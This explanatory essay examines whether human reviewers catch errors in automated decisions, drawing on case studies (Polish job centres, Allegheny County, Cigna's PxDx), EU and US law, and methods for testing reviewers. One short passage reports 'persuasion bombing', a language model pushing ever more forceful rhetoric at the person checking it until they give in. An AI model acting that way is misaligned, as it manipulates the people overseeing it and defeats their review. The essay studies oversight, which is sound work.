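The clerks mostly lacked the time to consider each case, and they feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. They don't seem to have thought highly of the software. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted to change it. A clerk can think a profile is wrong and approve it anyway because that is safer. This differs slightly from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong.

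The 1% may also understate how often clerks intervened. AlgorithmWatch describes offices where the computer's result effectively determined the decision, others where it was one part of a broader assessment, and some cases in which staff may have adjusted the result to suit the unemployed person. Clerks might have changed a person's profile by choosing different answers from the lists, which the system would not have recorded as an override.

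Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were much more willing to disagree. They answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county gave them software that scored each case's risk from 1 to 20. It labelled some of the highest-risk cases "mandatory", which meant a screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

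The county later discovered that a fault had put wrong data into the software, often by recording zeros for families that did have a history. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared the staff's decisions with both the displayed and corrected scores.

Staff decisions matched the correct scores better than the displayed ones. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the rest. When a case should have been mandatory, they were about as likely to investigate it even if the displayed score was more than 12 points too low. The results of the investigations supported these decisions. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of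 those whose score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the rest.

Staff were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases the screen labelled mandatory, and 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. A case that narrowly missed the mandatory level might still deserve an investigation, and the corrected score is only the model's estimate of risk, which can't show what was happening to the child. The 43% of mislabelled cases that staff didn't investigate is therefore not a measure of how often they caught errors.

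De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that these reviewers did well because they heard the call themselves, could still look up the correct history in the family's records, and had learned the job before the software arrived. The Polish clerks had little time, feared their supervisors, and worked with software that used the answers they had just typed in. A claims office could resemble either workplace, depending on how its managers set up the review.

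### People who ignore the software

The best evidence that people don't simply do what a computer tells them comes from judges. In parts of the United States, software estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime if released before trial. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research, including the first randomised trial in real courts. Judges who saw the software's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who didn't see them.

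Judges did not become more complacent as they got used to the software. A study of sentencing in Virginia by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the risk scores influenced judges less over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance.

In one study of 62 judges, some outperformed the software by overriding it, apparently because they paid attention to aggravating circumstances and violent charges. Others did worse and tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which wasn't a particularly useful clue. Hiring managers may have the same weakness. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites research on 15 service companies in which managers who made more exceptions to a hiring test made worse hires on average. This is only a correlation, and managers with weaker applicants might have had to make more exceptions.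 But it is a reason to measure wrong overrides as carefully as missed errors.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment in admissions at a selective American university. The researchers built two similarly accurate models to score applicants, but the models put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. Showing the more favorable score didn't meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the models disagreed substantially.

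These findings are strong evidence against a general law that people defer to machines, but there are good reasons not to apply them directly to claims offices. Judges are unusually independent, and no supervisor marks them down for disagreeing with a score. Their software is also mediocre. The pretrial tools that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss score between 0.64 and 0.73 at telling higher-risk from lower-risk defendants, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Someone who often sees a tool fail has little reason to become complacent about it. The admissions officers saw a rough score beside a full application, and the university did not tell anyone to accept or reject an applicant because of it. A reviewer in the invented office, by contrast, sees a finished decision that needs only her approval.

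The type of task matters too. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do. Most claims decisions are closer to diagnosis, because they depend on facts such as whether a pipe burst. An adjuster can check those facts, but accepting a wrong proposal is probably a greater danger than rejecting a correct one.

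### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Time is the most obvious constraint. At $37 an hour, the invented office's $4 review buys about six and a half minutes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives some idea of how much more time can help, although its reviewer was an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checking another AI's drafts. The model caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. It did well with a single lookup because it often picked a suspicious line, but the less obvious errors took much more work. The experiment counted each lookup as three minutes, so six and a half minutes would allow about two. If people's catch rates rise with time in a similar way, the assumed 60% is optimistic.

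People who are short of time look for substitutes for a full check. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use AI agents to write software. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and one shortcut was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. An adjuster might similarly confirm that the payment matches the extracted invoice total and approve the claim. This would catch a payment error but miss a total misread from the invoice.

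Disagreeing with the system usually takes more work and carries more personal risk than agreeing. An adjuster can approve a proposal with a click, but to change it she may have to write a justification and defend it later. She can point to the system if she approves a wrong denial, but she alone is responsible if she wrongly pays a claim the system recommended refusing. The Polish clerks' fear of supervisors shows how strong this pressure can be, though Allegheny's staff often overrode the score even when they needed a supervisor's permission, so an approval rule doesn't by itself stop people from disagreeing.

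Money, like fear, can discourage people from questioning an AI's advice. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment in which people acting as loan officers could see why an AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another. They often chose not to look, especially when their bonuses depended on repayment. An adjuster whose bonus depends on closing files quickly would have a similar reason to skip the explanation.

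Steven Randazzo, a researcher at Harvard, told MIT Sloan that a language model can respond to disagreement with increasingly forceful rhetoric until the person checking its output is convinced or worn down. He and his colleagues call this "persuasion bombing."

Even a reviewer who has time and is willing to overrule the system can't correct a misread invoice if her screen shows only the extracted figure. WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a press release about research at MIT, reports that AI advice can make people less accurate if they don't realise that it repeats something they already know. Suppose an adjuster reads a summary that gives the damage as $1,400 and then sees a proposal to pay $1,400. She may think that two sources agree, when both figures come from the same misread digit.

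A suggested answer can also pull a person's own answer toward it, an effect called anchoring. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions, with the option to decline any of them. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reports that when people had the advice, "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3% and correct answers fell from 27% to 9%. It made little difference whether people asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unrequested.

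Rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones helped, but people with AI still declined to answer much less often than people without it. In a claims office, "I don't know" would mean phoning the homeowner or asking a colleague who understands floods, and a confidently worded proposal from the AI may stop an adjuster from doing either. The questions were hard and the AI was always wrong, so the 9% figure doesn't show how often reviewers catch errors in ordinary work.

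People may also fail to notice the agent's influence. After the experiment by Herdagdelen and colleagues, more than half of the specialists rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned it. Reviewers' own reports are therefore a poor measure of whether they think independently.

### When mistakes become rare

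As the software improves, its errors become rarer, and people are worse at finding things they rarely see. Researchers call this the prevalence effect and have found it in baggage screening and radiology. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) examined it in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* by having students sort images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed an average of 51.1% of those images. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common, but they also raised more false alarms.

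Boredom is only part of the explanation for this. The students knew how common cancerous cells were in each batch, and it makes sense to want more evidence before reporting something rare. But they would also have had to consider the harm of missing a cancer. An adjuster who has approved 30 good proposals in a row might likewise give the next one the benefit of the doubt, although a mistake in it could cost a homeowner $6,000.

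A second opinion may not help. Epping and colleagues found that the majority verdict of several students missed even more of the rare cancerous cells than individual students did, because most students made the same mistake. Changing the feedback worked better. On a commercial platform for labelling medical images, where 20% of the images to be labelled showed cancerous cells, people missed fewer of them when 50% rather than 20% of the practice images with feedback were cancerous.

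The students were looking at cells without any AI proposal. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested a setup closer to current office software. They had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed, and sometimes code with a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Many ran checks, but not ones that could have exposed the problem.

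A visible failure may put people back on guard. Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, and one recalled that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to check things. The interviews did not establish whether such alertness lasts. Handling claims differs from writing code, but a misread invoice that leads to a tidy letter and a plausible payment is also a silent defect, and it wouldn't remind an adjuster to check.

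Wrong overrides also matter more as the software improves, because there are more correct proposals that staff could wrongly change. The table shows the effect in the invented office if the software gets better at the 2,000 claims it sends to staff, while the 160 errors among straight-through claims stay the same.

| Wrong proposals | Catch rate | Wrong-override rate | Mistakes left without review | Mistakes left with review |
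|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 60% | 2% | 460 | 314 |
| 5% | 60% | 2% | 260 | 238 |
| 5% | 40% | 1% | 260 | 239 |
| 2% | 60% | 2% | 200 | 215 |

When 5% of proposals are wrong, the reviewers remove a net 22 mistakes a month. At $200 each, that saves $4,400, but the reviews still cost $8,000. The result is almost the same if the reviewers become less suspicious, as the prevalence effect would predict, and so catch a smaller share of the wrong proposals and wrongly change a smaller share of the correct ones. When fewer than about 3.2% of proposals are wrong, reviewers who are as suspicious as before add more mistakes than they remove.

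Claimants as a group are still better off with the better software, since even the worst result in the lower rows leaves fewer mistakes than the office has today. But the reviewers contribute much less to that improvement, and good software plus human review may not beat good software alone. The office could send staff only the kinds of claims that the software still often gets wrong, which would keep mistakes common in the files they read. But staff would then review fewer claims, and more of the remaining mistakes would be in files that nobody checks.

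## How to test whether a review is real

The main laws on automated decisions require a person to take part, and they describe that person's role with words such as "meaningful", "competence" and "authority", which someone has to turn into things an inspector can check. They don't require an office to measure how often its reviewers catch errors or wrongly override decisions.

### What the law requires, and from when

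The best-known rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

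An office could try to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by hiring someone to approve whatever the software proposes. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a proposal that reviewers almost always approve might count as the decision, although the case involved two separate companies rather than software and a reviewer in the same office.

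In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the new text would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a draft compromise among national governments appears to have dropped the change. The proposal was still unfinished in spring 2026.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that these people be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override a result and stop the system. Article 26 requires the office that uses the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence,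 training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* sets out.

Neither passage sets a minimum time for a review or a minimum catch rate. The duty on automation bias is also rather weak, because a reviewer can know that people trust computers too much and still do it herself. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this bias between the supplier and the office. The supplier has to make it possible for reviewers to be aware of the bias, but the office controls how many claims they have to review.

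These duties haven't started yet. For the kinds of system relevant here, an amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates the amendment to 27 July 2026. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026), systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030.

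Many claims offices will fall outside these duties. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a list of examples, classes software that recommends whether someone should receive unemployment benefit as high-risk. The Act's insurance category covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, so it excludes software that decides whether a health insurance claim is valid or how much to pay. A tool that summarises medical reports for a benefits officer can also escape the duties, on the ground that the officer must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding, but a busy officer is likely to skip that check. The Commission planned to finalise its guidelines by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026).

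Britain has loosened its rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22, with effect from February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by software alone, as long as they tell the people affected, let them respond, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. But the Act improves the definition of a solely automated decision, which is now one with "no meaningful human involvement", so an employee who clicks "approve" without looking doesn't change the decision's legal status.

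In the United States, the clearest rules concern health insurance. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues to decide on medical necessity. AI may not refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Texas has barred automated systems from making such refusals, even in part. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

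State insurance laws generally don't apply to employers who pay their workers' medical bills themselves, and those employers cover most Americans who have workplace insurance. These health laws also don't cover other kinds of claims, such as a homeowner's claim for a burst pipe. A broader Florida bill, which would have required a qualified person to make decisions to deny insurance claims, failed in 2025.

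Congress twice considered overriding state AI laws in 2025. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill, and in December negotiators left a similar measure out of the annual defence bill. President Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so insurers have to follow these laws unless a court or Congress overrides them.

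### Five conditions an inspector can check

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes several mistaken assumptions about reviewers in its TechDispatch paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). One is that a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it. Others are that reviewers have real authority, that their screens let them use it, and that they know what they are supposed to do.

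A review can fail in different ways. When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to adjust grades in 2020, its outside advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used. At some Polish job centres, managers discouraged or forbade staff from overriding the profiling software. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, software compared tax and welfare records and generated debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

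TechDispatch takes four conditions for effective oversight from a study by Sterz and colleagues: a way to intervene, access to relevant information, freedom to override, and "fitting intentions", meaning the reviewer is trying to prevent harm. It adds expertise and enough time. An inspector can't observe intentions, but she can look at what the office rewards and punishes. She could check the other five conditions in a few days.

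| Condition | What the inspector does | A sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Has a reviewer change the payment on a test claim, and counts the steps | Approving takes one click, while changing needs a manager |
| Information | Looks for the original invoice on the reviewer's screen | The screen shows only the figure the software extracted |
| Competence | Gives reviewers old claims with known answers and no proposal | They can't reach the right answer unaided |
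| Time | Times experienced staff doing a careful check, then reads the daily quota | The quota allows less time than the check takes |
| No penalty | Compares the bonuses and appraisals of staff who override often and seldom | Overriding costs people money or promotion |

A reviewer who overrides often may deserve a bad appraisal if most of her changes are wrong, so an inspector checking for penalties would have to look at a sample of her overrides before blaming the manager. An office could also meet all five conditions and still miss most of the mistakes, because the conditions only make a good review possible. Failing one is therefore strong evidence against the review, but passing all five is only weak evidence for it.

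### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Time is the easiest condition to test from records, and time records can reveal a lot, as they did at Cigna, a large American health insurer. In March 2023, ProPublica and the Capitol Forum published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation by Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong. It described a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis".

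The software compared the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses that Cigna accepted as reasons for it. If the codes matched, Cigna could pay automatically. If they didn't, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor said that a batch of 50 took about 10 seconds. Internal records showed that over two months in 2022 the doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

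At that speed, 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours of doctors' time. If the doctors had spent six and a half minutes on each, as the invented office's reviewers do, they would have needed 32,500 hours, or more than 100 full-time doctors for those two months. A few of the reviews could still have been careful, but not many. Even if the doctors had spent the whole 100 hours on five-minute reviews, they could have read only one file in 250.

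Cigna answered that PxDx speeds up payments to doctors for common, fairly cheap tests and treatments. The company said the review doesn't deny anyone care because it happens after treatment, and that the software only matches codes and isn't AI. Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that Cigna also called the first lawsuit "baseless" because only a small subset of services goes through PxDx.

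The point about speed is fair for the claims that match, since nobody needs a doctor to approve a routine payment, but the complaint is about the claims that Cigna refused. A refusal after treatment can still leave the patient with the bill.

Whether PxDx is AI matters for laws that regulate AI specifically, but has little to do with whether a doctor reviewed the claim. A simple list of codes and a sophisticated model can both be wrong about a patient if the reason for the test is in the medical file but not in the code.

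However, the 1.2-second figure doesn't show how many refusals were wrong. If Cigna's list was accurate, most of them may have been right, and longer reviews would have changed few of them. But the time record is strong evidence that doctors weren't examining individual cases, which is the finding that matters if the insurer has promised an examination.

That promise is central to the litigation. Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. At the end of March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let their claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty proceed, given Cigna's requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He dismissed the claims for denied benefits but allowed the patients to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial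 Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025).

The case has since shrunk from six named patients to two. Judge Drozd accepted Cigna's argument that three of them lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, and a fourth left in August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The ruling on standing points to a difficulty for patients, who can't easily tell which process produced a refusal.

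Those two still hope to represent a much larger group. The parties proposed in their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) to finish their written arguments on whether they can in March 2027, and the trial date is 30 November 2027. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. A second group of patients is suing over PxDx in Connecticut, and the two cases share witnesses. So more than three years after the investigation, the courts had not decided whether a review of this kind was good enough.

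### Why the override rate proves little

How often reviewers override the system is a limited test of whether a review is real, because very different reviewers can have the same override rate. A regulator who wants something quicker than a lawsuit might still ask for this figure, since most offices can produce it in minutes.

Let w be the share of proposals that are wrong, d the catch rate and f the wrong-override rate. Then

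override rate = wd + (1 − w)f.

Even if the office knows w, this is one equation with two unknowns, so many combinations of d and f fit the same result. Compare the invented office's reviewers with a second team that sees the same 2,000 proposals, 15% of them wrong:

| | The office's reviewers | Another team |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 60% | 10% |
| Wrong-override rate | 2% | 10.8% |
| Wrong proposals corrected | 180 | 30 |
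| Correct proposals spoiled | 34 | 184 |
| Proposals changed | 214 (10.7%) | 214 (10.7%) |
| Mistakes left among the 2,000 | 154 | 454 |

Without review, 300 of the 2,000 decisions would be wrong. The office's reviewers reduce that to about 150. The other team, which is choosing almost at random, raises it to 450. A regulator who saw only the override rates would rate both teams the same.

As with the Polish clerks, the catch rate can't exceed the override rate divided by w, the share of recommendations that are wrong. TechDispatch cites an outside audit of VioGén, software that Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, which found that officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. If 15% of the recommendations were wrong, the officers caught at most a third of the errors, but if only 2% were wrong, they could have caught them all. A very low override rate is a warning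 sign when the software is known to make many mistakes, but a moderate rate is little assurance that reviewers are catching them.

Setting a target would make the figure even less useful. If a manager told the second team to override at least 10% of proposals, the team would already be doing so.

### Planting known mistakes

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to put claims with known mistakes into the queue and count how many of those mistakes reviewers correct. Airport security does something similar. TechDispatch describes how "threat image projection" adds fictional weapons to X-ray images of bags at unpredictable moments, then immediately tells the screener whether she caught or missed them.

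Suppose the invented office plants 50 mistakes in a month and reviewers correct 30. The estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% margin of about 14 points, so the true rate is probably between 46% and 74%. This sample is easily large enough to distinguish the two teams in the table, since we would expect the second team to catch about 5, but it is too small to tell whether training has raised the rate from 60% to 65%. To shrink the margin to 5 points, the office would have to plant nearly 370 mistakes.

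The office also needs test claims it knows to be correct, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by changing everything. Out of 200 such claims, it would expect the first team to wrongly change about 4 and the second about 22. At $4 a review, 250 test claims cost $1,000 in reviewers' time. Preparing them costs more, and someone has to make sure no payment or letter goes out for them.

A test of this size can measure the office's catch rate, but not an individual reviewer's. If 20 reviewers share 50 planted mistakes a month, each sees two or three. After a year, each would have seen about 30, which still leaves a margin of error of nearly 18 percentage points on her catch rate. A manager who used the monthly scores to set bonuses would mostly be rewarding luck. Reviewers might also start changing doubtful proposals to protect themselves, which would raise both the catch rate and the number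 of wrong overrides.

The result also depends on which mistakes the office plants. Suppose 25 of the 50 are misread invoices, of which reviewers catch 23, and 25 are burst pipes filed as floods, of which they catch 7. The overall catch rate is 60%. But if four fifths of the system's real mistakes are of the second kind, the catch rate on live claims is about 41%. The office should plant copies of mistakes it has found, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. The test still can't cover a kind of mistake that nobody has noticed yet.

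### A second blind decision

When the office doesn't know the right answer to a claim in advance, it can have a second employee decide the claim without seeing the system's proposal or the first employee's decision. TechDispatch distinguishes this from the more common arrangement in which a second person checks the first person's work, and so may be swayed by it. The AI Act has one such requirement. Before an authority or company acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition in a public place, at least two competent people must usually verify it separately.

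The main benefit of blind review is that it shows how strongly the system's proposals influence reviewers. Suppose reviewers who see the proposals agree with 89 out of 100, while colleagues who decide the same claims without seeing them reach the system's answer on 78. The proposals probably swayed reviewers in about 11 cases. That may be good or bad, since most proposals are correct, so a senior adjuster has to settle the disagreements.

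A hundred blind decisions a month would take nearly half a full-time post. The method also fails when both employees work from the same faulty information. If neither can see the invoice, both will arrive at $1,400 and the office will record their agreement as a success, so at least one of them should start from the original documents.

### Time logs and later outcomes

Time logs take little extra work because the software usually keeps them already, and they cover every claim. The office should look at the whole spread of times instead of the average. If a careful check takes at least four minutes and reviewers finish a third of the files in under 20 seconds, they can't have checked that third carefully, even if the average looks reasonable. Recording whether the reviewer opened the invoice also helps.

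Managers can use a log to prove that a review was too short, but not that a long one was done well. The reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else, and she will do so more often if she learns that her manager times reviews. The right minimum review time also depends on the task. TechDispatch points out that it takes less time to confirm that a photograph shows a person driving than to judge whether the driver is breaking the law.

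The office can also compare decisions with what happened later. If it refused a burst-pipe claim as flood damage and then found the plumber's report, it has learned something no reviewer knew at the time. In Allegheny County, researchers used the results of investigations to show that call screeners had been right to distrust some of the scores. Because outcomes come from outside the office, they are especially useful for finding mistakes that reviewers and the software share.

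Outcomes are slow, and they are missing for the claims an office most wants to know about. A homeowner who receives too much rarely reports it. A homeowner who is wrongly denied and gives up looks the same in the records as one who was never entitled to anything. An insurer that treated a low number of successful appeals as proof of good reviewing could improve its score by making appeals harder. A random audit of finished decisions avoids this problem.

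Time logs are a good place to start for an office that has never tested its reviewers, because they might show within a day that the review isn't happening. If the times look plausible, planting mistakes gives the most information for the money.

### Should an office have to prove that review works first?

All these tests happen after an office has started using the software. Ben Green thinks that governments, at least, should test it first. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as Article 22 does. Others stress that staff must keep their discretion, or demand that their involvement be meaningful.

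The argument has two steps:

1. Most research suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them, such as noticing a faulty recommendation.
2. A policy that relies on them anyway gives faulty software an appearance of safety. Agencies can adopt software that they couldn't otherwise defend, and when it does harm, they and the supplier can blame the employee who approved the result.

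The second, more original step in Green's argument is that a useless human check increases the danger, whereas a useless safeguard normally just wastes money. Green argues that the agency would have looked harder at the software, or rejected it, if nobody had promised that a person would check.

Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. It would also have to provide evidence that the proposed human review works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would see the justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm until it had passed a democratic review. Green doesn't want governments to ban the software outright or let it decide alone. TechDispatch takes up Green's proposal and recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment, in addition to human oversight.

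The first step of the argument now seems too broad. Allegheny's screeners resisted many wrong scores, and judges have often ignored software without becoming more complacent over time. People's ability to oversee a system seems to depend on their information, workload and experience. This weakens the general case against human review, but it arguably strengthens the case for Green's remedy. If some offices review well and others badly, the law should not assume that they all review well, and each office should have to show how well it does.

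A more serious difficulty is that the proposal holds software to a standard that clerks have never had to meet. Before automation, few claims offices knew what share of their decisions was wrong. If an agency has to prove that its new system and reviewers work, but can keep the old process without proof, claimants may be left with the worse of the two. A fair comparison would test both processes on the same claims. Green's demand for evidence that the algorithm improves decisions could allow for this comparison if someone also measures how staff perform without the algorithm.

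Human review can also expose a bad system instead of legitimising it. The surviving claims against Cigna depend on the company's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care. Without that requirement, the insurer would have been free to automate the process, and the 1.2-second review time would have been merely embarrassing. So a duty to review gives claimants something to enforce. But the patients needed journalists with access to internal records, and until then Cigna could point to its doctors' signatures. A duty to publish review times and test results would make the review requirement much easier to enforce.

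An office that hasn't yet installed a system can approximate this test with a trial in which the software's proposals have no effect. Staff go on deciding real claims as before, while some of them review a separate set of finished claims with planted mistakes. These reviewers will probably be more careful than usual because they know it is a trial, so the share of mistakes they catch is likely to be an upper limit on what they would catch in normal work.

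The office also has to decide beforehand what would count as proof. Suppose the catch rate must be at least 50%. Correcting 30 of 50 planted mistakes wouldn't be enough, because the true rate could be as low as 46%. Correcting 56 of 93 would just about be enough. Without a fixed standard, a manager who has already paid for the software could describe almost any result as encouraging.

Green's proposal is harder to apply to private insurers, which have no voters to consult. State insurance regulators could take the public's place and approve the review process, much as many already approve prices. They would need staff who could judge the evidence, and pressure from the industry might lead them to approve weak systems. The legal scholar Johann Laux has suggested designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be biased or mistaken. As TechDispatch summarises the idea, organisations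 would justify their systems in detailed reports, supervisors would serve limited terms, several people or bodies would share decisions, and the public would see the results of tests on the reviewers.

It would be sensible to limit the term of the regulator's approval, as well as the supervisors' terms, because reviewers who help now can do more harm than good once the software improves. The office would still be following the approved procedure, and nobody would discover the harm until someone repeated the test.

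## What claimants must do to get an error corrected

After the invented office's reviewers have finished, 314 of the month's 10,000 decisions are still wrong. Claimants who received too little can ask the office to look again, but this means more work for people who have already filled in the forms.

*Administrative Burden* (2018), by Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, gives the standard account of this work and divides it into three costs. Learning costs are the effort people spend finding out what they are entitled to and how to get it. Compliance costs are the forms, documents, phone calls and fees. Psychological costs include stress, shame and a loss of control. Herd and Moynihan argue that these burdens are often a political choice, because a government can spend less on a benefit by making it harder to get, without openly cutting it. An insurer could likewise spend less on claims by making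 them harder to pursue.

### From the refusal letter to court

Suppose the system classifies the homeowner's burst pipe as a flood and refuses the whole $7,400 in a letter citing the flood exclusion. Her kitchen was under water, so she may well think she had a flood. In a home policy, "flood" usually means water rising from outside, such as from a river, but she has to learn that from the policy, an agent or a search. She has to do this work before she knows whether she could recover any money.

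Patients may get vague reasons when insurers refuse their claims. Americans buy Marketplace plans for themselves under the Affordable Care Act. Of the reasons these plans' insurers gave the government for refusing claims in 2024, 36% were "other" and 25% were administrative, according to *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health-policy research organisation KFF. The letters to patients may have been more specific. Since January 2026, insurers have had to give specific reasons when they refuse prior authorization, California Insider reports.

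The claimant then needs proof. A plumber's report would probably be enough, but the plumber may not have written one, and the split pipe may already be at the dump. Seeing what the software recorded as the cause of loss would help her most, but she may have no right to see it, let alone correct it. A patient usually needs a letter from a doctor, and so depends on a busy clinic as well.

Appeal deadlines vary widely. A patient with marketplace insurance has 180 days to appeal to the insurer. In Medicare Advantage, the private version of the federal insurance program for people who are over 65 or disabled, the usual limit is 65 days. But if the plan decides to stop paying for a stay in a nursing facility, it may give just two days' notice, and the patient can get a fast appeal only by asking before noon on the day before coverage ends.

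The appeal goes first to the insurer that made the decision. Home insurance has no federal appeals process, so the homeowner would complain to the company or use the appraisal clause in her policy, as the adjuster Tim Parker did for his storm damage. Each side picks an appraiser, and an umpire settles any disagreement between them. Appraisal usually decides the amount of a loss, not whether the policy covers it, so it would help her if the software had misread the invoice, but probably not if it had classified the pipe damage as flood damage.

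After that, claimants can seek outside review or go to court. Patients can take some refusals to an independent reviewer, but in a 2023 survey that KFF cites, only 40% of insured people thought they had a legal right to do so, and 51% weren't sure. The homeowner can complain to her state's insurance regulator or sue. In many states a $7,400 dispute fits in small claims court. She wouldn't need a lawyer there, but she would have to explain an insurance exclusion to a judge while her ceiling was still missing.

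If all this took 15 hours, and her time is worth the adjuster's $37 an hour, it would cost her $555, which is well worth it to recover $7,400. But the average mistake in the invented office costs $200, so even a claimant certain of winning would lose money by spending more than about five hours on it. With an even chance of winning, the limit falls to just under three hours. It can therefore be sensible for a claimant to give up, which leaves the money with the office.

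### How many people appeal, and how many win

Most people never try to get an error corrected, or give up partway. The table uses federal data and figures from insurers' websites, which KFF collected in the marketplace analysis, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), and *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026).

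| Program | What the insurer refused | Year | Share refused | Refusals that people appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all insurers | Prior authorization | 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, six largest | Prior authorization, non-urgent | 2025 | 12% | not published | 67% |
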